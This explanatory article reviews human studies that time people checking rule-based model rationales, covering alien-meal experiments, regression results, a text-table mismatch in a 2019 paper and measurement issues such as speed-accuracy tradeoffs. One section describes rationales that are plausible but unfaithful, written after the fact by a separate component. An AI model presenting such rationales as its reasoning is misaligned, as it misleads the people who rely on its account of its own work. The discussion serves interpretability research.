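# Human checking of model rationales as a measure of interpretability

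## What people check when they check a rationale

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from data how to turn an input into an output. A hospital's model, for example, might estimate a patient's risk of stroke from their medical record. Most modern models are too large for even the engineers who trained them to read through, so developers often supply reasons with the output, such as a few rules, a highlighted passage of the input or a paragraph of text. A *rationale* is whatever a model, or a system attached to it, presents as the reasons for an output.

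In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a machine-learning system interpretable if its workings can be presented to a person in terms the person understands. This definition doesn't specify how to measure interpretability. One way is a timed test. An experimenter shows a person an input, a rationale and an output, asks whether the output follows from the input and rationale, and records how long the person takes and whether the answer is correct. If people check one rationale faster and more accurately than another, the experimenter counts it as more interpretable.

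### A worked example

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, ran such tests with invented recommendations for aliens. A supposed machine-learning system had studied each alien's tastes and now proposed a meal. A small case in the style of their materials has two rules as its rationale:

- coughing or checking the news means windy
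- weekend and windy means fruit and grains

The input is "weekend, coughing". The output is an apple and bread.

To check this output, a person starts from the input and looks for a rule that it satisfies. The rule about fruit and grains requires both a weekend and wind, but wind is not in the input. The rule about wind requires either coughing or checking the news, and the alien is coughing, so the person can add "windy" to the known facts. It is now both the weekend and windy, so the meal must contain fruit and grains. Narayanan and colleagues showed a small dictionary of food categories on the screen so that everyone would sort the foods the same way. An apple is a fruit and bread is a grain, so the output follows, though it would not if the meal were an apple and cheese.

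Judging whether an output follows from a given input and rationale is a *consistency check*. The rationale in the example is a *decision set*, a list of independent if-then rules that map inputs to outputs. "Windy" is an *intermediate concept*, a condition defined inside the rationale and used by its other rules. Narayanan and colleagues call intermediate concepts *cognitive chunks*, borrowing psychologists' word for several items that memory can hold as one.

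A person checking consistency takes the rules as given, so it does not matter that coughing has nothing to do with wind. The questions were about aliens because nobody has prior opinions about what an alien eats on a windy weekend. Each question also concerned a different alien, so participants could not carry anything over from the last one.

### Four questions under one name

Narayanan and colleagues call the consistency check "verification". Other researchers use the word for other questions, and the answers can differ even in a case as simple as the alien's lunch.

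In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use "verification" to mean *error finding*, which is judging whether the reasoning in a rationale contains a mistake, and where. Their participants read a language model's step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, decided whether each solution was correct, and if not, picked out the faulty step. The step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Suppose a model is given the two alien rules and writes: "The alien is checking the news, so it is windy. It is also the weekend, so the meal should be fruit and grains. An apple and bread will do." In the input, the alien is coughing, not checking the news. The first sentence is therefore mistaken, though harmlessly, because coughing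 also leads to "windy". Someone who checks the meal against the input and the two rules will accept it, while someone looking for errors should flag the first sentence.

A reasoning step can be mistaken in more than one way. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade step-by-step reasoning, distinguishes a step's groundedness (whether it is true to the information in the question) from its validity (whether the inference contains an error). The sentence about the news is not grounded, but the inference from news to wind is valid under the rules.

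An *answer check* tests whether the output is correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification this way. In their clearest example, a system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. A person can trace the path to confirm the answer without knowing how the system found it. Fok and Weld argue that a rationale helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it allows this kind of confirmation. The alien rules do not allow it. If the alien has stopped liking apples since the system studied it, the recommended meal follows from the rationale but is still wrong. Conversely, an apple and cheese could fail the consistency check and still please the alien.

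Real models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of model solutions in which people marked the errors. On its olympiad-level mathematics problems, the share of correct-answer solutions with invalid reasoning reached 51.8%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates, but it shows that checking the answer is not enough to find errors in the reasoning.

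The remaining question is whether the rationale describes what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms. A rationale is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing; it can be either without being the other. For example, a model might recommend an apple and bread to every alien in all weathers, and a separate program might then write two rules that fit the recommendation. The output follows from the rules, the reasoning contains no errors, and the alien may well enjoy the meal, but the model never used the rules. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a real design with this weakness, in which an added component learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones.

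Evidence that the rationale is made up has to come from experiments on the model, not from reading the rationale more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need a rationale. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, suggest altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the output changes. A similar test for the alien model would remove "coughing" from the input and run the model again. If the model returned apple and bread whatever the input, the rule about wind would probably have no effect on its answer. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that a faithful trace can be incorrect. If the model really did misread "coughing" as "checking the news" and wrote that down, its rationale would accurately report a mistake.

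Researchers use "faithfulness" in more than one sense, so the term does little to keep these questions apart. Lee and Hockenmaier found that in work on reasoning traces it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to a consistency check. Researchers also use it in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, to mean a match with the model's internal process.

### Why researchers wanted to measure performance

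Before 2017, most claims of interpretability rested on inspection. A researcher would choose a type of model that seemed readable, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, and then optimise within that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They do not consider this unreasonable, since humans are both the judges and the intended readers, but they object that it cannot settle comparisons. For example, counting features and examples will not show whether a model that relies on a few input features is easier to follow than one that relies on a few typical examples.

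Size raises the same difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues remark that everyone agrees a decision tree with five nodes is more interpretable than one with 5,000, but this doesn't show where people start to struggle, or whether a designer should focus on removing rules, shortening them or defining fewer new terms. According to an earlier paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person who fully understands a model should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time, and what counts as reasonable is subjective. Researchers can measure how long people take, but someone still has to decide how short a time is short enough.

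Asking people which rationales they find clear would be easier than testing how well they use them, but the two measures can give different results. In the experiments of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users' ratings of a rationale's quality did not appear to predict how much it helped them work out what the model would do. A rationale may also persuade people without telling them much. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones for this reason, and Narayanan and colleagues cite the distinction when they exclude persuasion from their study.

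Tests with people remain rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on anyone. The search must have missed papers that ran a user study without mentioning it in the abstract, so the true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave it at 7%. They add that many of the studies they found amounted to asking participants whether the system was explainable, yes or no.

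### Levels of evaluation, and what a task requires

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the experimenter examines the diagnoses. This gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.

*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it in a few minutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer three examples. People might choose the better of two rationales, predict the model's output from an input and a rationale (*forward simulation*), or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

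*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

For the alien's lunch, the functional measure might be a count of two rules and one intermediate concept. The human-grounded test is the timed consistency check. An application-grounded test would need a real caterer serving real aliens, and would score the caterer on the meals. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't include the consistency check among their examples, but it clearly belongs at the human-grounded level. Their general advice that a researcher's claim should match the type of evaluation behind it therefore applies. They also list designing a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one as an open problem.

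Narayanan and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic tasks. An intrinsic task requires only the rationale and the input and output it refers to. Examples are the consistency check and the *counterfactual question* of whether a verdict on an output would change if one part of the input changed. An extrinsic task also requires facts about the world. Examples are spotting when a system is about to make a dangerous mistake and deciding how far to trust it. By this standard, an answer check is usually extrinsic, and judging faithfulness requires facts about the model that the rationale alone cannot supply. Error finding can be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on the error. A reader can spot the false sentence about the news from the input alone, but needs some knowledge of weather to object that coughing does not bring wind.

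Narayanan and colleagues chose an intrinsic task because it is easier to control. In an extrinsic task, participants who know more about the subject will do better regardless of which rationale they see, and a rationale can raise people's trust without making them better at telling good outputs from bad. They still describe extrinsic tasks as "ultimately what we care about".

### The argument for the measure

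People's success at checking aliens' meals matters mainly if it is a sign of something larger. The argument that it is needs four premises, reconstructed here because no single paper sets them all out.

1. A rationale is interpretable to the degree that people can use it.
2. Faster and more accurate checks show that a rationale is easier to use.
3. A rationale that is easy to check is also easy to use in other ways.
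4. Using the rationale well amounts to understanding the model.

If all four hold, quick and accurate checking shows that people understand the model.

Premise 1 follows Doshi-Velez and Kim in defining interpretability by what the rationale does for a human reader. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the larger follow-up to the 2018 experiments, explicitly supports premise 2 by giving response time as an example of an objective measure of interpretability. The same experiments lend some support to premise 3, because broadly the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in consistency checks, forward simulation and counterfactual questions. However, all three tasks are intrinsic, unlike the uses that matter most.

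Premise 4 draws a conclusion about the model from the rationale, so it depends on the rationale being faithful. In the earlier example, the model gives every alien an apple and bread. A participant could master the two rules, check a hundred meals without an error, and still not know that the model ignores the weather. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues more generally that it is not enough for an explanation to be understandable and useful to people, because a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process.

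The researchers who devised the alien experiments did not assert premise 4. Narayanan and colleagues speak of "modest but concrete strides" and call the consistency check the simplest intrinsic setting. Lage and colleagues say that their tasks test how well people understand the explanation, and they leave for future work how these tasks relate to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model. The stronger reading has since become more common. Zhou and colleagues report that a growing body of work treats accuracy at verification, by which they mean judging whether a model's reasoning is valid, as a key indicator of comprehension. The original experiments could not have supported a conclusion about understanding a model anyway, because they contained no model and the experimenters wrote the rules by hand.

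## Experiments that timed people checking rules

Narayanan and colleagues wrote their rules by hand so that they could change one property of a rationale and hold the others fixed. When a learning algorithm produces more rules, it usually also changes their length and the conditions they share, so a slower check could have several causes. With hand-written rules, the experimenters could measure which kinds of complexity slow people down, and by how much.

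### The 2018 design

Every experiment had two versions, one about alien meals and one about alien medicine. In the medical version, the input was a list of symptoms, the rationale was a treatment strategy for the alien, and the output was a set of drugs. Participants already knew that bread is a grain but could not know what an invented drug does, so all the drugs in a class began with the same letter (the antibiotics were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin), and the on-screen dictionary listed the classes. Each medical question had the same logical form as a question about meals, so any difference in results between the two versions would probably come from the subject matter.

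One experiment in each version varied the size of the rationale. The decision set had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and its output clauses had a maximum of either 2 or 5 terms, such as "fruit" or "grains". Narayanan and colleagues lengthened the output side of the rules because people can scan the input side for the words they need, but have to read the output side to the end.

A separate experiment varied the number of intermediate concepts from one to five, and also how the rules presented them. In the example of the apple and bread, "windy" has its own line. The same rationale can do without the name:

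- weekend and (coughing or checking the news) means fruit and grains

When a concept is unnamed, the rule spells it out wherever it is needed. The papers call named concepts explicit and unnamed ones implicit. Participants had to work through every concept in the rationale to reach the answer and could not skip to the one that mattered.

The remaining experiment varied how many times the input conditions appeared in the rules, from one to five. If "weekend" appears in five rules, a person checking a weekend meal may have to read all five to find the one that applies.

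The team chose these factors after pilot trials that varied more of them. Whether a clause joined its terms with "and" or "or" made no significant difference in the pilots, so the main experiments did not vary it. People in the pilots also followed the rules more easily as a list than as paragraphs, and with inputs and outputs in different colours, so the team used that layout.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person took part in only one experiment. After a tutorial and practice questions, they answered 10 or 12 questions in random order. Half of the outputs were consistent with the rules, so someone who always answered "yes" would be right half the time. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed. A timer ran from when each question appeared until the participant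 submitted an answer. The participant then rated the rationale from one to ten.

The analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions, many of whom were apparently clicking through for the payment. It also excluded one person who spent more than ten minutes on a single question. This left 452 of the original 600 participants, with between 70 and 88 in each experiment. Most lived in the United States or Canada, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

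### Reading a weight as seconds

To estimate what each kind of complexity costs, Narayanan and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. For the size experiment with meals, the fitted line is:

predicted time = constant + 3.77 × (number of lines) + 1.34 × (number of output terms)

The number in front of each factor is its weight. Time is in seconds, so a weight of 3.77 means each additional line adds 3.77 seconds to the predicted time if the number of output terms stays the same. Going from two lines to ten adds about 30 seconds. Concepts are either named or unnamed, so the weight for that factor is the average difference in time between the two.

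Before running the regression, the team kept only the times for correct answers and subtracted each participant's average from their times, so that a slow reader would not make a rule set look hard. A linear regression implies that the tenth line adds as much time as the third, which may not be true.

Each weight comes with a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the factor made no difference. With many tests, a few small p-values will turn up by chance. Narayanan and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. They report 30 tests, so their threshold is about 0.0017.

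### What slowed people down

Every kind of added complexity made people slower. An extra line added 3.8 seconds with meals and 3.3 with medicines. An extra intermediate concept added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds, and an extra repetition added 2.4 and 2.1. An extra output term added the least time, 1.3 and 1.7 seconds, and neither increase was significant at the corrected threshold. The increase from repetition was significant at that threshold for meals but not for medicines.

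An extra concept added more time than an extra line, partly because of how the experimenters built the questions. People looking for the rule that applied could dismiss an irrelevant line at a glance, but the answer depended on every concept, so each one added a step of reasoning as well as some text. The 8.4 seconds is the time added by a concept that the reader had to use. A concept irrelevant to the alien in question would probably add less.

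### The follow-up with three tasks

Lage and colleagues repeated the six experiments in 2018, recruiting 150 people for each, and published the full results in 2019. Participants now did three tasks with each rule set: the consistency check, forward simulation and a counterfactual question. In the size experiment, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 output terms. They had 1, 3 or 5 concepts in the concept experiment, and each input condition appeared 2 to 5 times in the repetition experiment. The three versions of a question had the same logical structure but different words, so that participants would not recognise it. Of the 900 recruits, only 367 met the criteria for inclusion, with 52 to 70 in each experiment.

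The 2019 regressions pooled the three tasks. They allowed for some tasks being slower overall but gave each kind of complexity a single weight, so the 2019 figures are averages across tasks, not the effect on consistency checks alone. The table below compares them with the 2018 figures. All values are changes in response time in seconds, and bold marks those that pass the Bonferroni correction. The threshold is stricter for the 2019 results, at about 0.0008, because they include 66 tests.

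| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **3.8** | **3.3** | 1.0 | **1.2** |
| One more output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | **2.4** |
| One more intermediate concept | **8.4** | **4.6** | **5.9** | **6.0** |
| Concepts unnamed instead of named | **−15.3** | **−11.8** | **−7.9** | **−13.0** |
| One more repetition | **2.4** | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

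Each concept again added the most time, about 6 seconds. The time added by each line, however, fell to about a third of its earlier value. Lage and colleagues do not discuss the drop, but it may have occurred because every input condition in their size experiment appeared three times, however long the rule set was. Most of the extra lines would then have been irrelevant to the alien in question, and people could have skipped them. Averaging over three tasks may also have changed the figure.

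Repetition had no statistically significant effect in 2019, but the estimate for medicines, 1.9 seconds per repetition, came from only 52 people, too few to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. It was also close to the 2.1 seconds found the year before. Together, the two studies suggest that repetition slows people slightly.

The subject matter made little difference to the overall pattern. Lage and colleagues counted 21 cases, across times, accuracy and ratings, in which a factor had a significant effect in at least one version. The effect clearly ran in the same direction in both versions in 19 of these cases, and one version was inconclusive in the other two.

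### A mismatch between the text and the table

The 2019 results are best cited from the table, which contradicts the text. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe version. In the table, only the clinical results remain significant after the correction. The p-values for lines are 0.000014 (clinical) and 0.003 (recipe), and those for output terms are 0.00007 (clinical) and 0.04 (recipe).

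Three other remarks in the text mix up the recipe and clinical versions. According to the text, people found unnamed concepts significantly easier only in the recipe version, but in the table this holds only for the clinical version. The text also gives the recipe version as the exception to a finding about slow counterfactual questions, and the clinical version as inconclusive for two comparisons involving consistency checks, but the table shows the reverse in both cases.

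The labels in the 2019 table are correct and the text is wrong. Lage and colleagues reported the recipe experiments separately in a 2018 workshop paper, and the weights and p-values there exactly match the table's recipe column. The conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), repeats the mistake. It does not affect the ranking of the kinds of complexity, but someone relying on the text would conclude that the length of a rationale matters for food and not for medicine, when the evidence for an effect of length is stronger for medicine.

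### Named and unnamed concepts

Both teams expected names to help. Psychologists have found that people can hold about seven items in memory at once, and that they can remember more by grouping them. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Narayanan and colleagues therefore predicted that people would check a rationale faster if it defined "windy" once than if it spelled out "coughing or checking the news" each time.

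People checked the rules faster when the concepts were left unnamed, by 15 seconds with meals and 12 with medicines. Narayanan and colleagues called this perhaps their most unexpected result. It held up in 2019, when the differences were 8 and 13 seconds.

Part of the explanation could be that a named concept needs a line of its own. The 2018 rule sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added about three lines. At the time per line measured in the size experiment, three lines would take 11 seconds with meals and 10 with medicines, which is most of the time saved. For 2019, three lines would take only 3 to 4 seconds, well short of the 8 and 13 seconds that people saved. The estimate is rough, since it applies times measured on one group of people to another, but it suggests that names cause some further difficulty.

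That difficulty might be an extra search. A person who sees that the alien is coughing can look for "coughing" and, with the unnamed rule, find it in the rule that decides the meal. With the named rule, the person finds only the definition of "windy" and then has to search the list for that word. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant words might remove the effect. The memory research may also be a poor guide, because the rules stayed on the screen and participants didn't need to memorise them.

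"Windy" is a familiar word, but it does not suggest coughing or checking the news, so participants had to look up its definition. A doctor reading a rule about fever does not need to look up "fever". Lage and colleagues list the familiarity of the concept among the things to test next.

Experiments on logic programs, which are also made of rules, give mixed evidence on whether meaningful names help people understand rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a 2017 study by Schmid and colleagues in which people answered questions about a family tree using rules for relations such as "grandfather". People did not answer consistently faster when the rules had meaningful names than when they had meaningless ones. In 2018, however, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported that anonymous names affected how well people understood such programs.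 Algorithms that invent concepts typically give them no meaningful label. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this can make long rule sets much harder to understand, and tests whether language models can supply the names.

These results do not conflict with those of the alien experiments, because these studies compare a good label with a bad one, while the alien experiments compared a label with no label. A concept called "p17" could be worse than one called "fever", and both could be slower to check than a rule that lists the symptoms.

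Spelling concepts out also becomes impractical when they build on one another. *On Cognitive Preferences* gives the example of rules that decide whether the number of true conditions among five is odd or even. This takes 16 rules without intermediate concepts and 8 with three intermediate concepts. By the same formulas, ten conditions would need 512 rules without intermediate concepts and 18 with them. In the 2019 alien experiments, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little text. Lage and colleagues want to know whether unnamed concepts keep their advantage when a concept recurs more often, though it would be surprising if they kept it indefinitely.

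### Accuracy and ratings

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly as the number of lines grew and rose slightly with the number of intermediate concepts. Both trends appeared in both versions of the experiment, but they remained statistically significant after correction only in the medicine version. Naming the concepts made no detectable difference.

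The rise is odd because concepts also slowed people down the most. Narayanan and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and careful thinking, and suggest that some kinds of complexity may force people to concentrate. The 2019 results don't support this, since the weights for concepts were slightly negative in both versions and no kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Both teams believe their instructions made the effects appear in response time instead of accuracy, because people told to put accuracy first slow down before they start making mistakes.

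In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what small trained models would output, and then what would happen if the input changed slightly. They measured complexity by counting the operations a model performs on a particular input. In one of their decision trees, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32 because it follows a longer branch. As the count rose, people took longer, and they made more mistakes with decision trees. Mistakes showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model, logistic regression and neural networks. Participants predicted outputs rather than checking them, but the result supports the link between complexity and time for trained models.

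People's ratings tracked response times more closely than accuracy did. On the ten-point scale used in 2018, each extra line lowered the rating by 0.17 points with meals and 0.19 with medicines, so a ten-line rationale scored about one and a half points below a two-line one. Repetition lowered ratings by a similar amount per unit. Each extra concept lowered them by 0.21 points with meals but had almost no effect with medicines. People rated rationales with unnamed concepts about a third of a point higher, but this difference was not significant after correction in either version, so the evidence at that stage that people also liked them better was weak.

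The 2019 scale ran from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each line added 0.05 points of difficulty and each output term 0.12, in both versions. Each concept added 0.25 with meals and 0.18 with medicines, so going from one concept to five raised the rating by 0.7 to 1 point. This time the preference for unnamed concepts was significant for medicines. The effect of repetition was not significant in either version. Lage and colleagues add that the ratings may match the times partly because participants earned more per hour by answering faster.

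### Which complexity to penalise

The purpose of ranking these costs was to guide the training of models. A developer who wants a readable decision set can add a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises:

training objective = prediction error + λ × complexity

Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty a *regulariser*. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for simplicity. A large λ produces short rules that may fit the data badly, so it makes sense to penalise only the kinds of complexity that make rules harder for people to check.

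Lage and colleagues conclude that intermediate concepts should have the highest priority, followed by the size of the rule set, and that repetition has relatively little effect. They note that researchers had focused on keeping rules from overlapping, which amounts to penalising repetition, and suggest focusing instead on length and on whether and how a model introduces new concepts. If repetition adds little difficulty for the reader, a model can also use it freely to describe the data more accurately.

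The evidence supports the order of priority better than it supports any particular penalty. To set a penalty, a developer needs to know how many lines a concept is worth, and the two studies give different estimates. With meals, a concept added as much time as about two lines in 2018 and nearly six in 2019. Suppose an algorithm could either define one concept or write four more lines. By the 2018 figures, the concept is better because it adds 8 seconds and the lines add 15, but by the 2019 figures the lines are better because they add 4 seconds and the concept adds 6.

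It is also unclear what to count. A rule set learned from hospital records might define thirty concepts and need only two of them for a given patient. The alien experiments measured the effect of concepts that readers had to use, so they are weak evidence for penalising the other twenty-eight as heavily. The number of steps needed for a typical input, which is closer to what Slack and colleagues counted, might be a better target. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists several other properties that the alien experiments did not vary, including the number of different attributes in the rules and the number of values each can take, and notes that nobody had yet investigated the full set.

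## What checking time and accuracy measure

The seconds that each line or concept adds to checking time are useful to a developer only if they reflect how easy a rationale is to use. Premise 2 of the argument is that faster and more accurate checks do show that a rationale is easier to use.

An advantage of the timed check is that its scores do not depend on anyone's opinion of the rationale. The rules on the screen determine whether an answer is right, and a clock records the time. Checks are also cheap. Lage and colleagues paid $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average, so 900 sessions would cost $2,700 in pay. The alien setting largely kept participants' outside knowledge from affecting the results, which were broadly similar for meals and medicines.

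That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two versions shared their logical structure. The comparison mainly shows that the subject matter makes little difference. A confusing line in a rule set would appear in both versions and affect both sets of results in the same way.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call the quality a test is meant to measure a *construct*, and the degree to which the test measures it *construct validity*. A vocabulary test in very small print might give similar scores each time, but some of the variation between people would come from their eyesight. When people check rationales, the construct is how easy a rationale is to use, which nobody can observe directly. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, make the same point about interpretability in general, and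 infer a hidden "ability to interpret" from people's answers.

Checking time and accuracy depend on the rationale, but also on how cautious the readers are, how the page is laid out, who takes part and how many of the outputs are wrong. They would be a valid measure of interpretability if these other factors had little effect.

### Speed against accuracy

People can usually make a decision more accurately by taking longer over it. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews evidence of this in insects, rodents and primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual explanation, that a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. How quickly they gather it depends on their ability and the difficulty of the material, while how much they require depends on how cautious they are. A more cautious person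 will be slower and more accurate, even with the same ability and material, so neither speed nor accuracy alone directly measures ability.

The best-known model of this kind is the drift-diffusion model. In its simplest form, if evidence arrives at rate *v* and a proportion *p* of the answers are correct, the average time to decide is proportional to:

(2*p* − 1) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *v*²

At the same *v*, a reader who wants to be right 95% of the time takes about 50% longer than one who wants to be right 90% of the time, and a reader who wants to be right 99% of the time takes more than two and a half times as long as the 90% reader. An experimenter who saw only the times might conclude that the most careful reader had been given a much harder rationale. This problem also applies to checking rules, though the exact figures may not, because checking rules is a chain of deliberate steps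 and Stafford and colleagues simulated decisions of about one second.

In the alien studies, participants were told to put accuracy first, so difficulty mostly affected their response time. In pilot trials with time limits, accuracy fell sharply because people preferred guessing to running out of time. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would have turned their effects on response time into effects on accuracy. The finding that complexity slows people down rather than causing mistakes is therefore partly a result of the instructions. A doctor with only two minutes per patient might make more mistakes because they can't take longer.

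Narayanan and colleagues see equal accuracy as an advantage, because it makes time a fair way to compare two rationales. Counting times only for correct answers also keeps quick wrong answers from making a rationale look easy, but it doesn't exclude lucky guesses, and guesses on a yes-or-no question are right half the time. Suppose people answer 90% of the questions correctly and every error is a failed guess. Another 10% of the answers will then be lucky guesses, so a ninth of the "correct" times will come from people who had not worked out the answer. If people give up sooner on harder rationales, those times will make the harder rationales look easier than they are.

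In the 2018 medicine experiment, each additional intermediate concept made people 4.6 seconds slower but also more accurate. The gain in accuracy seems to have been about 4 percentage points per concept. Narayanan and colleagues report a weight of 0.043 per concept and call the analysis a logistic regression, which would put the weight in log-odds and imply a smaller gain. But with about 730 answers, a log-odds weight that small could not reach their p-value of 0.00044, whereas the weight makes sense as a change in the proportion correct. On that reading, going from one concept to five made people 18 seconds slower and 17 points more accurate.

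The rationale with one concept is therefore better by checking time, but the one with five is better by accuracy. If complicated rules made readers more cautious, the trade-off between speed and accuracy explains both changes. The choice of questions could also explain the rise in accuracy, which did not recur in 2019. Each number of concepts appeared in only two questions, so one unusually easy question with many concepts could have produced much of the rise. In a different task, Dinu and colleagues found that the difficulty of individual questions varied more than almost anything else they measured.

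Combining time and accuracy into one score does not remove the disagreement between them. A common "efficiency score" divides time by accuracy, and lower is better. Someone who takes 40 seconds at 70% accuracy scores 57, and someone who takes 58 seconds at 87% scores 67, so the faster person gets the better score. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, a study of people's sense of number, found that efficiency scores correlated highly with average response time and not at all with the accuracy-based measures. Stafford and colleagues report that the researchers who first proposed the score advised against using it where people trade speed for accuracy. Stafford and colleagues recommend fitting a decision model to both measures, which estimates caution separately from the rate at which evidence arrives.

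### Searching and reasoning

Response time includes reading, looking for the relevant rule, reasoning and answering. People check rules 8 to 15 seconds faster when the concepts are unnamed, which helps show how much the search matters. The two versions are logically equivalent, so the difference must come from how the rules present the logic.

Some of that difference could still be reasoning, because a named concept adds a step. The reader has to conclude that it is windy before applying the rule about the meal. The highlighting that Lage and colleagues suggest could separate the two explanations, but it would need to cover "windy" as well as "coughing", because the reader has to find both. If the gap disappeared, the extra time was probably spent searching, whereas any gap that remained would probably be due to the extra step.

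Lage and colleagues expected repeated conditions to slow people down, citing research on visual attention which found that people must search through items one at a time when the target differs from the rest only in a combination of features.

In the pilot trials, the position of the boxes, the colour of the text and the order of each rule ("if A then B" or "B if A") all affected both time and accuracy. The same rationale would therefore get different scores if it were displayed differently. That is acceptable if the aim is to test a rationale as users will see it, but it matters when a developer decides what to change. If readers lose time searching, the software can highlight the relevant words without any change to the model. Adding a penalty on intermediate concepts during training might reduce predictive accuracy when coloured text would have been enough to fix the problem.

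### Who took part and how they were paid

Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their recruits, almost all because they did not answer all three questions correctly in either of two practice sets. The team explains that designers of interpretable systems usually have trained experts in mind, and that long training was not realistic on an online marketplace. They therefore selected people who already had basic competence with logic, reasoning that people to whom the rules were "extremely foreign" would have added noise to the results. They concede that some of the excluded recruits could have learned the task with more training, and that the filter may have inflated accuracy.

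The reply is reasonable if the results are meant to guide the design of rule sets for experts. However, the excluded group probably included both careless people and people who found the rules hard, and the test is supposed to detect that difficulty. After a short tutorial, only about 41% of recruits could use the rules reliably, or took the trouble to. This is evidence about how interpretable decision sets are to the public, though Lage and colleagues treated it as data cleaning. They also checked that the remaining participants in the meal and medicine experiments were similar in age, gender, education and region. This supports comparisons between the two versions, but does not show that the people who stayed resembled those who were removed.

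The way participants were paid could have distorted mainly the ratings. Everyone received $3 however long they took, so finishing in 15 minutes paid $12 an hour and finishing in 25 paid $7.20. Participants may have disliked slow questions because they lowered their hourly pay. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether people still prefer the same rationales when they have no task to complete and no reason to hurry. Until that is tested, the match between ratings and response times is poor evidence that either one measures ease of use.

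The flat payment also rewarded speed, although participants were told to be accurate, and this may have made them all less cautious. This incentive can't easily explain why concepts took longer to check than lines, because the pay was the same for both.

### Two kinds of mistake

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, accepting bad rationales and rejecting good ones. A bad rationale here is one that does not support the output. *Signal detection theory*, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, measures the two mistakes separately. The *hit rate* is the share of bad rationales that a reader catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good rationales that a reader flags as bad.

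| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy when half the rationales are bad | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when 5% are bad | 61.5% | 79.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | 0.16 |

The readers would have the same accuracy in a balanced experiment like those with the aliens, where half of the outputs were wrong. When only 5% of the rationales are bad, accuracy depends mostly on how readers treat good ones. Reader A, who rejects 90% of bad rationales and accepts 60% of good ones, then has an accuracy of 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 60% = 61.5%.

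The last two rows separate a reader's ability to tell good from bad from the reader's willingness to flag:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

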